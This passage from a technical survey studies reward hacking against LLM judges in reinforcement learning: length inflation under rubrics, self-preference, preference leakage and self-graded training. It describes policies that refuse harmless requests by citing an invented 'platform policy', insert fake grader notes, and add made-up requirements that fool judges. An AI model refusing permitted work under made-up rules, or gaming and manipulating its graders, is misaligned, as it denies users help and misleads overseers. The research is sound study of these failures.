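The presence-based criteria in the first five rows carry 90.2% of the weight, and the last two rows carry 8.6%. Disclaimers improved the most, probably because nearly the same sentence works in many medical answers.

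An example with invented numbers shows why such a rubric encourages longer answers. Suppose it gives one point for each of nine facts and one point for containing no false statements. A policy adds five claims to an error-free answer, each with a 30% chance of earning a new point and a 10% chance of being false. The expected gain is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 points. The chance of at least one false claim is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, so the expected loss is 0.41 points. Further false claims don't lower the score, because the answer has already lost the point for accuracy.

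The policy's responses grew during training from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt at different stages of training and found that length had a correlation of 0.53 with the share of presence-based criteria met, and essentially none with the share of other criteria met.

Responses that met more presence-based criteria also contained more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher proportion of them (−0.01). The extra errors seem to come from making more claims rather than less reliable ones. This matters for interpreting the drop in factual correctness because the rating scale counted errors, so a response three times as long can score lower even if each claim is as reliable as before.

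On HealthBench, where presence-based criteria carry 76.1% of the weight, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and its responses became 1.7 times as long. That fits the explanation, but the prompts also differed. To establish the cause, researchers would need to train policies on reweighted rubrics, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave to future work.

### A prompt optimizer that learned the judge's vocabulary

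Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports an exploit that relied almost entirely on wording. An AI agent reviewed contract clauses, flagged violations and wrote a rationale for each decision. A judge compared this rationale with a human reviewer's and passed or failed it. Wahi does not report whether this judge explained its verdicts.

A second language model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrote the agent's instructions to improve its scores. It found that the judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, and added an instruction to surround every rationale with boilerplate full of those terms. The pass rate for rationales rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding violations didn't change.

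This was prompt optimization, so the agent's weights never changed. The optimizer could also reason about failed cases, whereas a policy trained with GRPO learns only from its rewards. The example shows that a search for higher scores can discover a judge's vocabulary, but it doesn't show how quickly reinforcement learning would do so.

The evidence is also limited, because Wahi's compliance test sets had at most 19 cases each and the pass rates come from single runs. In a set that small, 23.1% must mean 3 out of 13, but no whole number out of 13 gives 80.0%, so the two figures either cover different numbers of cases or combine several sets.

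Some of the gain may have been deserved. In another case, Wahi describes a judge of the same kind failing a correct rationale because it lacked a standard phrase. The agent and the human reviewer agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement. The agent said the contractor couldn't control the outcome, while the reviewer said it was the wrong type of contract. If the judge had rejected other sound rationales for their wording, adding the expected terms would have corrected some unfair failures. The unchanged precision shows that the agent got no better at finding violations, but it doesn't measure the quality of the agent's explanations.

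### Telling learning from exploitation

Developers use rubrics because they want the policy to learn what good answers contain. If a rubric rewards naming dangerous drug interactions and the policy starts naming them correctly where they matter, it has learned something useful, even if it uses the rubric's exact words.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that the untrained model could already meet most criteria when they were listed in its prompt. The panel gave it 0.75 out of 1 with the medical rubric in the prompt and 0.25 without it. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.38 without the rubric. Much of what rubric training can legitimately teach is therefore which points to cover when the prompt doesn't list them.

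One test is to remove the required content and see whether the credit disappears. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 credited responses and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met a chosen criterion, leaving the generic statements. As a control, it deleted the generic statements and left the required content. When Fan and Yoon describe the judges, they mention scores but no rationales.

| Judge | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without the generic statements |
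|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

If credit had depended on the required content, the values in the middle column would be close to zero. Some deletions may have been incomplete, which would make part of the remaining credit legitimate, but that probably can't explain figures this high.

A developer could also paraphrase the response without changing its content. If the paraphrase loses credit, the judge is rewarding specific wording. The deletion test would not reveal this, because a judge can require both the right content and a certain phrase.

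A stronger judge can provide another check. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the "overclaim fraction", the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge from another model family marks as unmet. It identifies hacking mainly by a growing gap between the two judges' scores, since a constant gap could just mean that one judge is more lenient.

Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a measure that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and calculate how likely the same policy would be to write them without the rubric:

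Δ = average of (ℓ_prompt − ℓ_rubric)

Here ℓ_prompt is the average log-probability per token without the rubric, and ℓ_rubric is the average with it. Δ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to answer as if it had seen the criteria. In all four runs, Δ and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, Δ stalled or reversed partway through training while the training reward kept climbing.

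All of these tests rely on the rubric, so none would catch the response that puts Paris in Asia. In the medical run with the strong judge, Δ kept improving until the end, although judges without the rubric preferred the starting model. Detecting incomplete criteria requires a comparison that doesn't use them. Shan and Shao suggest checking whether rubric scores diverge from human preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues made that kind of comparison using language models instead of people.

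## Training a model against itself or its own family

The simplest choice of judge is the policy itself. DeepSeek did this for hard-to-verify tasks when training V4. The developer doesn't have to maintain a second model, and any improvement in the policy's reasoning may also improve its grading. But the judge may accept bad answers because they look like something it would have written.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs, or those of related models, higher than they deserve. This bias is hard to distinguish from accurate judgment because a strong model's answers are often better than other models' answers.

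### Separating bias from good judgment

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles and then judge the summaries without writing a rationale. In one test, the judge chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, and in another it rated a single summary from 1 to 5. The researchers ran each pairwise comparison in both orders and averaged the results, because order alone often decided the choice. Swapping the order reversed Llama 2's preference 89% of the time and GPT-4's 25% of the time.

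For every pair of models, the two judges' average preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 1. If both had judged correctly and on quality alone, the sum would have been exactly 1.

GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from other texts with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries better, the models' preference for those summaries rose roughly in proportion. The researchers took this as evidence, though not proof, that recognition causes the preference. But there is no objectively correct summary to compare against, so the models may sometimes have preferred their own summaries because they were better.

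Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used math, multiple-choice and coding questions with known answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models and output only a verdict. The researchers defined harmful self-preference as

H = (times the judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one) / (times its own answer is wrong and the other is correct)

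H was 86% for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. But when only one of the two answers was correct and this judge preferred its own, it was right 96.6% of the time.

Both figures can be true because the judge's own answer was rarely the wrong one. Suppose only one answer is correct in each of 1,000 comparisons, and it is the judge's own in 960 of them. The judge prefers its own answer in 950 of those 960 cases and in 34 of the other 40. It is then right in 950 of the 984 cases where it prefers its own answer, or 96.5%, but H is 34/40, or 85%.

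The second figure matters more during training. Reinforcement learning can teach the policy to give more of the wrong answers that the judge accepts, so a judge that is usually right about its own answers can still be a poor source of reward.

### Bias or a problem too hard to grade

A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because the problem is too hard for it. A model that can't solve a problem may not recognize a correct solution either, even when the wrong answer came from another model.

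Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by swapping the wrong answer. They first measured the probability that a judge chose its own wrong answer over a correct one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. The difference is the part that could be self-preference:

d = P(chooses own wrong answer) − P(chooses another model's wrong answer)

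The table gives some of their results for judges that output only a choice.

| Judge | Test | Questions | Chooses own wrong answer | Difference d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 20 | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU (multiple choice) | 50 | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH500 | 50 | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 58 | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
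| Gemma 2 27B | MATH500 | 99 | 42.7% | +1.4 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | MMLU | 123 | 43.2% | +0.9 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, the swap accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Some judges, especially the larger Qwen2.5 models, did show real self-preference beyond that, though the largest of them had few wrong answers to test.

The two studies differ on whether written reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges favored their own wrong answers less when they reasoned first. Roytburg and colleagues found that the benefit was inconsistent once they controlled for hard questions, and that Qwen judges often became more biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found self-preference in two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B, and it was not necessarily weaker than in the ordinary model.

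The remedy depends on why a judge accepts its own errors. If it can't detect them, an equally able judge from another company will probably accept many of them too.

### Self-preference in newer models

Recent judges still show self-preference. *GAUGE* (2026) compared how Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated AI agents on a 7-point scale. Claude gave higher ratings than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for others. This comparison removes any general leniency of the Claude judge. The bias did not change how well the judges agreed on the agents' ranking.

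Other estimates are smaller. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges from the Gemma and Llama families gave smaller models from their own families win rates 3.8% and 2.6% higher than other judges did. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found modest leniency toward responses from the judge's own family after adjusting for how strict each judge was and how often each model gave unacceptable responses.

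Hiding who wrote an answer seems to do little to stop judges from favoring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every medical judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced this bias by about 8%, rather than increasing it as might be expected.

The cause is still disputed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) contrasts the recognition explanation with one based on familiarity, in which judges favor text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) was designed to help separate the effect of shared model family from that of familiarity. Its judges never score their own outputs, and it records the probability each judge assigns to each response to measure how much familiarity explains the judges' preference for their own family.

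In training, how predictable a text is to the judge matters more than whether the judge or a related model wrote it. A policy that started as a copy of the judge will write text to which the judge assigns high probability, but a policy from another family can learn to write that way too.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favor a model that learned from the judge's outputs. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens when developers use the same model, or a related one, to write training examples and to grade the model trained on them. The student model picks up the teacher's style along with its knowledge, and the judge rewards that style.

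Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write answers to 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set. All three original models then judged the trained copies by comparing their answers to new questions. The researchers sorted the judges' rationales by what they discussed, so at least some of the judges wrote them.

For each student, they compared its win rate under its own teacher, W_own, with the average of that rate and its win rate under the other teacher, W_avg. The preference leakage score is the relative increase, averaged over the two students in a pair:

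(W_own − W_avg) / W_avg

If each of two students wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other's, the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%.

For Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% when teacher and judge were the same model. The score was close to zero for similar students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so the effect is not universal. Li, Sun and colleagues then varied the relationship between teacher and judge, using the GPT-4o and Gemini students.

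| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer learned from the judge's outputs, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Data writer learned from the judge's outputs, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

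Training on the judge's answers therefore mattered more than coming from the same company. A Mistral policy trained on GPT-4o's answers may be more similar to a GPT-4o judge than GPT-3.5 is.

The judges were no better than chance at recognizing their students' answers, so recognition probably didn't cause the effect. Style and format explain much of it. When another model rewrote the answers to remove distinctive style, the score for the GPT–Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing distinctive formatting reduced it to 9.8%.

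The score was only 5.2% when the related model chose between pairs of responses instead of writing the training data. Choosing is closer to what a judge does, so leakage may be a smaller problem when a judge gives the reward. But the students learned from a fixed set of choices, while a policy in reinforcement learning keeps producing new responses and gets a verdict on each. Leakage was also smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, which most of the training experiments below use.

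### A model that grades its own revisions

Scores can inflate even when nobody trains the model. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one model acted as both the author, which edited college application essays, and the judge, which graded each new draft. The judge wrote feedback and gave scores from 1 to 10, the author revised the essay, and the cycle repeated five times. Human graders scored the drafts using the same rubric.

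When GPT-3.5 was both writer and judge, the scores it gave rose well above the human scores, which fell at the end. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but by a smaller margin, and the human scores for its later drafts rose.

The same GPT-3.5 model gave scores close to the human ones when it graded each draft without seeing the earlier discussion. The gap between its scores and the human ones was also no longer statistically significant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. So using the same model in both roles was not enough to inflate the scores, and the shared history seems to have mattered more. Pan and colleagues didn't try a different model as the judge, so their results don't show whether a shared history would have misled it too.

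In a normal training loop, the judge doesn't see the policy's earlier attempts, though the policy can still adapt to the judge.

### Training on self-awarded grades

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives the most detailed account of a policy trained on its own verdicts. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B and the grade-school problems of GSM8K:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions.
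2. The same model graded each answer without seeing the correct one. An answer passed if its score was at least 0.5 out of 1.
3. Zhou paired answers that passed with answers to the same question that failed.
4. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from such pairs, made the passing answers more likely relative to the failing ones.
5. The updated model repeated the process once with another 128 questions.

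Following its prompt, the judge scored the answer, then scored the reasoning, and then wrote an explanation, so the explanation could not affect either score. Zhou's gold check was an exact match with the known answer.

Averaged over three runs on the 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. In a longer experiment with five rounds, acceptance stayed near 0.9 and accuracy still didn't improve measurably.

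Zhou kept accuracy low by turning off the model's thinking mode and forcing each answer into a short structured format that suppressed reasoning. The same model could solve 93% of the test problems when it worked them out for itself. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a policy makes many mistakes, but does not predict what would happen in ordinary training on grade-school math.

Since the same model wrote and judged the answers, training might have made it a more lenient judge without making its answers more convincing. To check, Zhou kept the original model as a fixed judge. On a subset of 128 test questions, this judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers the model gave before training and 89% of those it gave afterward, although the number of wrong answers barely changed. The accepted wrong answers also became shorter on average. They were neatly structured but contained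 arithmetic mistakes.

### How far acceptance can exceed accuracy

Let a be the policy's accuracy, FPR the judge's false-positive rate, and TPR its true-positive rate, which is the share of correct answers it accepts. The overall acceptance rate is

p = a · TPR + (1 − a) · FPR

Subtracting accuracy gives the gap:

p − a = (1 − a) · FPR − a · (1 − TPR)

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything. FPR and TPR are then both 1, and the gap is 1 − a.

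Before training, Zhou's policy had an accuracy of 0.209, and the judge accepted 96.4% of its correct answers and 65.1% of its wrong ones. That gives

p = 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716

and a gap of 0.507. In one of the three runs, training raised the FPR to 0.906 and left the TPR at about 0.965. With accuracy near 0.20, the gap becomes

0.80 × 0.906 − 0.20 × 0.035 ≈ 0.72

The average over the three runs was 0.735, not far below the ceiling of about 0.80. More than two thirds of the final gap existed before training, because the untrained judge already accepted most wrong answers.

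The ceiling follows from the fact that acceptance can't exceed 100%, although Zhou calls it a falsifiable bound. Zhou's version uses accuracy before training, so it could fail only if accuracy dropped. The empirical finding is how close training brought the gap to the ceiling.

### Accurate policies had less to gain

The formula also explains why Zhou found small gaps where the policy was usually right.

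| Qwen3 policy and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling, 1 − a | Gap after training | FPR after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning suppressed, GSM8K | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| 8B, reasoning suppressed, GSM8K subset | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| 4B, written reasoning, a variant of GSM8K | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| 4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

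In the single run with written reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers, but the policy gave few wrong answers. A poor judge can therefore produce a small gap, and the same judge could do much more damage on a harder task. On TruthfulQA the gap was negative, which means the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones.

Low accuracy can also occur without an artificial format. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write programs with normal reasoning and judge them itself, with hidden unit tests as the gold check. Before any training, the model got 30% of the programs right and accepted 44.5% of the wrong ones, for a gap of 0.275.

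Zhou then let the judge pick the best of 16 programs per problem. The gap between the judge's approval of its picks and their true pass rate grew from 0.20 with one program to 0.588 with 16, while the true pass rate rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. The judge was selecting from finished answers, so the result doesn't show what training would do, but suppressed reasoning can't explain the wider gap.

### The exact-match control and the Gemma runs

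To check whether DPO itself inflated acceptance, Zhou repeated the procedure but chose the pairs by comparing answers with the known solution, keeping everything else the same. The gap between acceptance and accuracy moved by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 0.03. When the judge chose the pairs, acceptance rose by 0.14 in this comparison and accuracy stayed flat. The judge's verdicts therefore caused the inflation. The small accuracy gain in the control also suggests that this short training could teach the policy little, even with perfect grading.

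Zhou also ran the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, as both policy and judge. Each run began from the same model and used 256 test questions.

| Run | Acceptance before → after | Accuracy before → after | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.652 → 0.813 | 0.242 → 0.234 | 0.579 |
| 2 | 0.656 → 0.863 | 0.242 → 0.234 | 0.629 |
| 3 | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.242 → 0.230 | 0.368 |
| 4 | 0.652 → 0.816 | 0.242 → 0.254 | 0.562 |
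| 5 | 0.652 → 0.641 | 0.242 → 0.242 | 0.399 |

Acceptance inflated in three of the five runs, with no significant change in accuracy in any of them. In those three runs, 40% to 44% of the policy's answers hit the length limit, compared with 14% before training. Acceptance didn't inflate in the third and fifth runs, so a developer who had run only one of those would have concluded that self-grading was safe.

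Llama-3.1-8B showed a weaker version of the effect when it judged itself. It accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, compared with 65% for Qwen3-4B. Both models graded themselves, so self-grading alone can't explain why one inflated its scores more than the other.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on its own evaluations became more accurate at first. With much longer training, its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator would approve. Giving the evaluator the correct answer on just 1% of prompts prevented the collapse.

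### Does self-preference cause the inflation?

Some forms of self-preference can't affect training at all. Suppose a judge adds the same bonus b to every response from its own family. All the responses in a GRPO group come from the same policy, so the group's average also rises by b, and subtracting it removes the bonus:

(r + b) − (mean + b) = r − mean

The 0.75-point effect in *GAUGE* would disappear in this way if it were the same for every response. Self-preference can still change what the policy learns if some responses in the group get a larger bonus than others, for example because they are closer to the judge's style. Even a fixed bonus can matter when the verdict is yes or no, since it may push a borderline wrong answer over the threshold.

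Zhou also trained the Qwen policy against a Llama judge, which should have removed any preference for the judge's own family. The gap after training was still 0.40 ± 0.09 over three runs, compared with 0.61 when Qwen judged itself on the same 128 test questions.

Self-preference probably explains little of that difference, because the Llama judge was stricter from the start. On the full test set, it accepted 48% of the untrained policy's wrong answers and about 75% of the correct ones. The formula gives a starting gap of about 0.33, compared with 0.51 for the Qwen judge. The Llama judge's advantage was thus about 0.18 before training and 0.21 after it. This comparison is rough because the two test sets differ.

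Haosen Wang's experiments with verdict-only judges seem to be even stronger evidence against self-preference. Late in training, a Qwen2.5 policy with half a billion parameters fooled the 7-billion-parameter judge from its own family much less often than it fooled Llama and OLMo 2 judges of similar size.

| Judge | Starting AUC | Starting FPR | Depth | Gap before training | Gap at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
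| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16.1% | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28.2% | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 26.8% | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 26.5% | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

The policy didn't fool Qwen2.5-7B the most, which suggests that a shared family wasn't the main danger. But that judge was also the best at telling right answers from wrong ones before training, which may have outweighed some self-preference. The comparison at 7 to 8 billion parameters therefore can't rule out self-preference.

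Qwen2.5-3B is a fairer comparison because its starting AUC and FPR were close to those of the Llama and OLMo judges. The policy fooled Qwen2.5-3B more deeply than it fooled Llama 3.1 8B, as self-preference would predict, but about as deeply as it fooled OLMo 2 7B, which is unrelated to the policy.

The larger Qwen2.5 policy was also less successful against a Llama judge than against a Qwen judge with a similar starting AUC. It reached a depth of 0.80 against Llama 3.2 3B (starting AUC 0.697) and 0.98 against Qwen3-0.6B (starting AUC 0.702). Llama judges may be harder to fool at a given AUC, but the Llama judge was the larger one in both comparisons, so size could also explain the results.

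Sharing a family with the judge may matter less after training than before it, because a policy could pick up the judge's habits during training. When Wang's policies trained against Llama 3.2 3B, they stopped marking their final answers with "####" and began writing "The answer is:", a common Llama style. But a policy trained against Qwen3-0.6B also dropped "####", so not every change of format is an imitation of Llama.

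### Training runs that change the judge's family

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to a direct test by measuring whether traits pass from judge to policy when the scores come from the same model and when they come from another family. Average transfer was 0.016 with the same model and 0.002 with the other family, and the uncertainty interval for the second figure includes zero. Where the paper compares how far the policies moved from their starting points, those trained on the other family's scores moved at least as far, so too little training doesn't explain the difference.

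What a policy absorbs from its judge can therefore depend on whether the two share a model. But the study measured the transfer of traits, not the acceptance of wrong answers. It also compared identical models with models from different families, so it doesn't show what happens with two different models from one family.

Other researchers have checked for family bias only after training. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a Qwen3.5 judge rewarded a Qwen3.5 policy that played a caregiver. The researchers worried that the policy might learn phrases or ways of hedging that Qwen favors instead of better care, so they rescored its responses with DeepSeek-V3.2. Rescoring can reveal disagreement between the judges, but it can't show how the policy would have turned out if DeepSeek had judged it during training.

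No published training run seems to have changed only the judge's family while measuring how many wrong answers the judge accepts. To do so, researchers would need policies from two families and would have to train each against judges from both. If F is the rise in the false-positive rate during training, with the policy's family written first and the judge's second, the effect of a shared family is

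D = (F_QQ − F_QL) − (F_LQ − F_LL)

where Q is Qwen and L is Llama. Here are some invented results:

| | Qwen judge | Llama judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Llama policy | 0.15 | 0.45 |

D is (0.30 − 0.40) − (0.15 − 0.45), or +0.20, so each policy exploits its own family's judge more than the general quality of the judges and policies would predict. A reader who looked only at the top row might conclude that a shared family is harmless, because the Qwen judge does better against both policies.

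Zhou's runs cover all four of these combinations except a Llama policy trained against a Qwen judge, though the models differ in size. Wang used only Qwen policies, so that study covers only the top row.

The subtraction works poorly if one judge already accepts nearly every wrong answer, because its false-positive rate can hardly rise further. Researchers should choose judges that start with similar true- and false-positive rates on the same answers, preferably answers written by a model from a third family. They should also avoid models that learned from each other's outputs, since preference leakage could make judges from two families behave as if they came from one.

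Roytburg and colleagues' swap could help explain a positive D. At several points in training, each judge would grade both policies' wrong answers to the same questions. If a judge accepted more wrong answers from its own family, the researchers could rewrite the answers in a neutral style and see whether the difference disappeared. They would need several runs of each combination of policy and judge, because Zhou's five Gemma runs differed a lot even with the same policy and judge.

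## Exploits that carry over to other judges and benchmarks

Zhou could compare the judge's verdicts with known answers, so the inflation was easy to see. Essays and advice have no known answer, and developers often check a trained policy by having a second judge grade it. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) tested its training method with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, then had GPT-4.1 grade the same responses. The method still beat the alternatives on all four benchmarks. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, and its method again had the highest average.

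An exploit transfers if it gets undeserved verdicts from a judge that the policy never trained against. A second judge can't expose an exploit that transfers to it. If researchers know which answers are wrong, they can measure transfer as the rise in the second judge's false-positive rate during the policy's training. Otherwise, they see only that both judges' scores rise, as they would if the policy had really improved. Nothing suggests that the gains in these two papers came from exploits, but agreement between two judges can't rule that out.

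### A policy that refused harmless requests

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as their gold judge. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and they fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges on the results. They then trained policies against the small judges on about 117,000 other prompts. The gold judge graded the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts at different stages of training.

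Some of the small judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. They learned from the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores, and then GRPO mainly taught them to format their output correctly. Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges got increasingly high scores from both their own judge and the gold judge. The gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

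When the researchers read the responses of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge, they found that it was refusing to do the tasks, even though these curves look like a success. For example, when a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, it replied that "platform policy" did not allow it to write essays or any other text. It then added a marker suggesting that the response was over, followed by a comment that reads like a grader's note: "This response correctly refused the task, gave a clear reason, and offered alternatives."

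After the comment, the model wrote an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had requested, and repeatedly stated that the request violated it. The researchers inspected more than 100 responses and found the same strategy throughout.

gpt-oss-120b gave this refusal a 9. Its reasoning treated the invented policy as real, concluded that a refusal was therefore correct, and repeated the policy's self-praise almost word for word. It also noted that the response contained no adversarial content.

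The grading prompt already warned against this kind of trick, because Liu and colleagues had seen manipulative responses in preliminary runs. They put markers around each response and told the judge to treat everything between them as the response, and to rate any response designed to win a high score as very poor. After discovering the refusals, they changed the prompt's format, content and structure to target the strategy, and added rules to the system prompt. None of these changes worked, although OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b to resist prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model is only supposed to process).

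### High scores on Arena-Hard

The researchers then tested the policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with 250 creative writing prompts and 500 "hard prompts", which include software engineering and math problems. Unlike in training, the judge was GPT-4.1, the prompts came from a different source, and the judge compared two responses instead of scoring one. GPT-4.1 explained its reasoning before each verdict.

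The benchmark compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts. A model as good as the baseline scores 50%. The benchmark can also apply "style control", a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting. The table gives percentage scores for two of the trained policies and some of the models Liu and colleagues compared them with.

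| Model | Creative writing | Same, without style control | Hard prompts | Same, without style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 89.3 | 86.8 | 80.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pairwise judge | 90.8 | 99.2 | 86.2 | 97.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a scoring judge | 89.6 | 85.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 88.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 67.6 | 60.6 | 61.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 31.8 | 8.2 | 8.7 |

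The policy that had learned to refuse (third row) ranked above Gemini 2.5 in creative writing. The comparison doesn't include the untrained Llama-3.1-8B, but a Llama model with almost nine times as many parameters scored only 36.4% on creative writing and 8.2% on hard prompts.

The policy in the second row trained against an 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned and then chose the better of two responses. Its reward for each response was the share of the other responses in the group that it beat:

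r(yᵢ) = (number of other responses that yᵢ beats) / (G − 1)

where G is the size of the group. In a group of eight, a response that beats five of the other seven earns 5/7, or about 0.71. Since the judge has to compare every pair, this training took roughly six times as long as training with a scoring judge.

This policy nearly matched o3 on both parts of the benchmark. It did much better on hard prompts than the other policy, perhaps because its training, like the benchmark, involved comparing two responses. But its judge was also twice as large, so the experiment can't separate the two possible causes.

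Style control lowered this policy's scores by 8 to 11 points but raised the scores of the policy that refused tasks. It adjusts for how a response looks, so a short refusal that cites an invented policy can avoid losing points.

### Requirements the user never set

The policy trained with the pairwise judge usually used a different trick. In one example, a user asked for a Python script that takes a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The policy wrote a script, then restated the request with requirements it had invented. The answer now had to have exactly two headings, "Answer only" and "Requirements", contain exactly the policy's own script, and end with the word "done". The policy repeated its script in that format, declared that this answer met every requirement, and added dozens of lines such as "END OF FILE".

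For hard prompts, Arena-Hard tells the judge to write its own answer before it grades the two responses, which should give it an independent standard. But the judge, GPT-4.1, had already seen the policy's whole response, and its own answer contained the two invented headings, the policy's script and the final "done". It then criticized o3-mini's script for ignoring the required format, praised the policy's response for including nothing extra, and judged the policy's response significantly better.

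The winning script probably wouldn't even run, because it calls a "screenshot" function that the video library it uses doesn't seem to have.

Arena-Hard asks the judge to write its own answer first for hard prompts, but not for creative writing. The policy that refused tasks scored 39.1% on hard prompts and 89.6% on creative writing, so having the judge answer first may have made the refusals less convincing. But the two parts also differ in their prompts and baseline models, and the video example shows that answering first doesn't help if the judge copies the policy's invented requirements into its own answer.

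These results come from one starting model. Policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not reach the same level, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. The Arena-Hard scores come only from GPT-4.1, although Gemini 2.5 is the benchmark's other default judge. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both OpenAI models, so testing with Gemini would have shown whether the exploits also work on another company's judge.

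### Other judges accept a self-trained policy's errors

Zhou also had other judges grade the self-trained Qwen3-4B policy's answers. Like the policy's own judge, these judges scored each answer before explaining and had no reference answer.

The table covers all 1,319 test questions in one of the three runs. The rates for correct answers follow from Zhou's figures for how well each judge separated right from wrong answers. The last column uses Wang's fooled fraction, the rise in the false-positive rate divided by the largest possible rise.

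| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Correct answers accepted, before → after | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 94.5% → 93.5% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 94.6% → 93.1% | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 97.1% → 96.9% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 75.0% → 65.0% | 0.17 |

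All five judges accepted more wrong answers after training, though only one of them was used in training. Gemma-3-12B, from a different company, was fooled nearly as much as the policy's own judge and more than either of the larger Qwen judges. A developer who had chosen Gemma as a second judge would have seen acceptance rise and might have concluded that the policy had improved.

Transfer to the Llama judge was much weaker. But that judge also came to accept a smaller share of correct answers, and by the end it hardly distinguished them from wrong ones, accepting 65% of the correct answers and 57% of the wrong ones.

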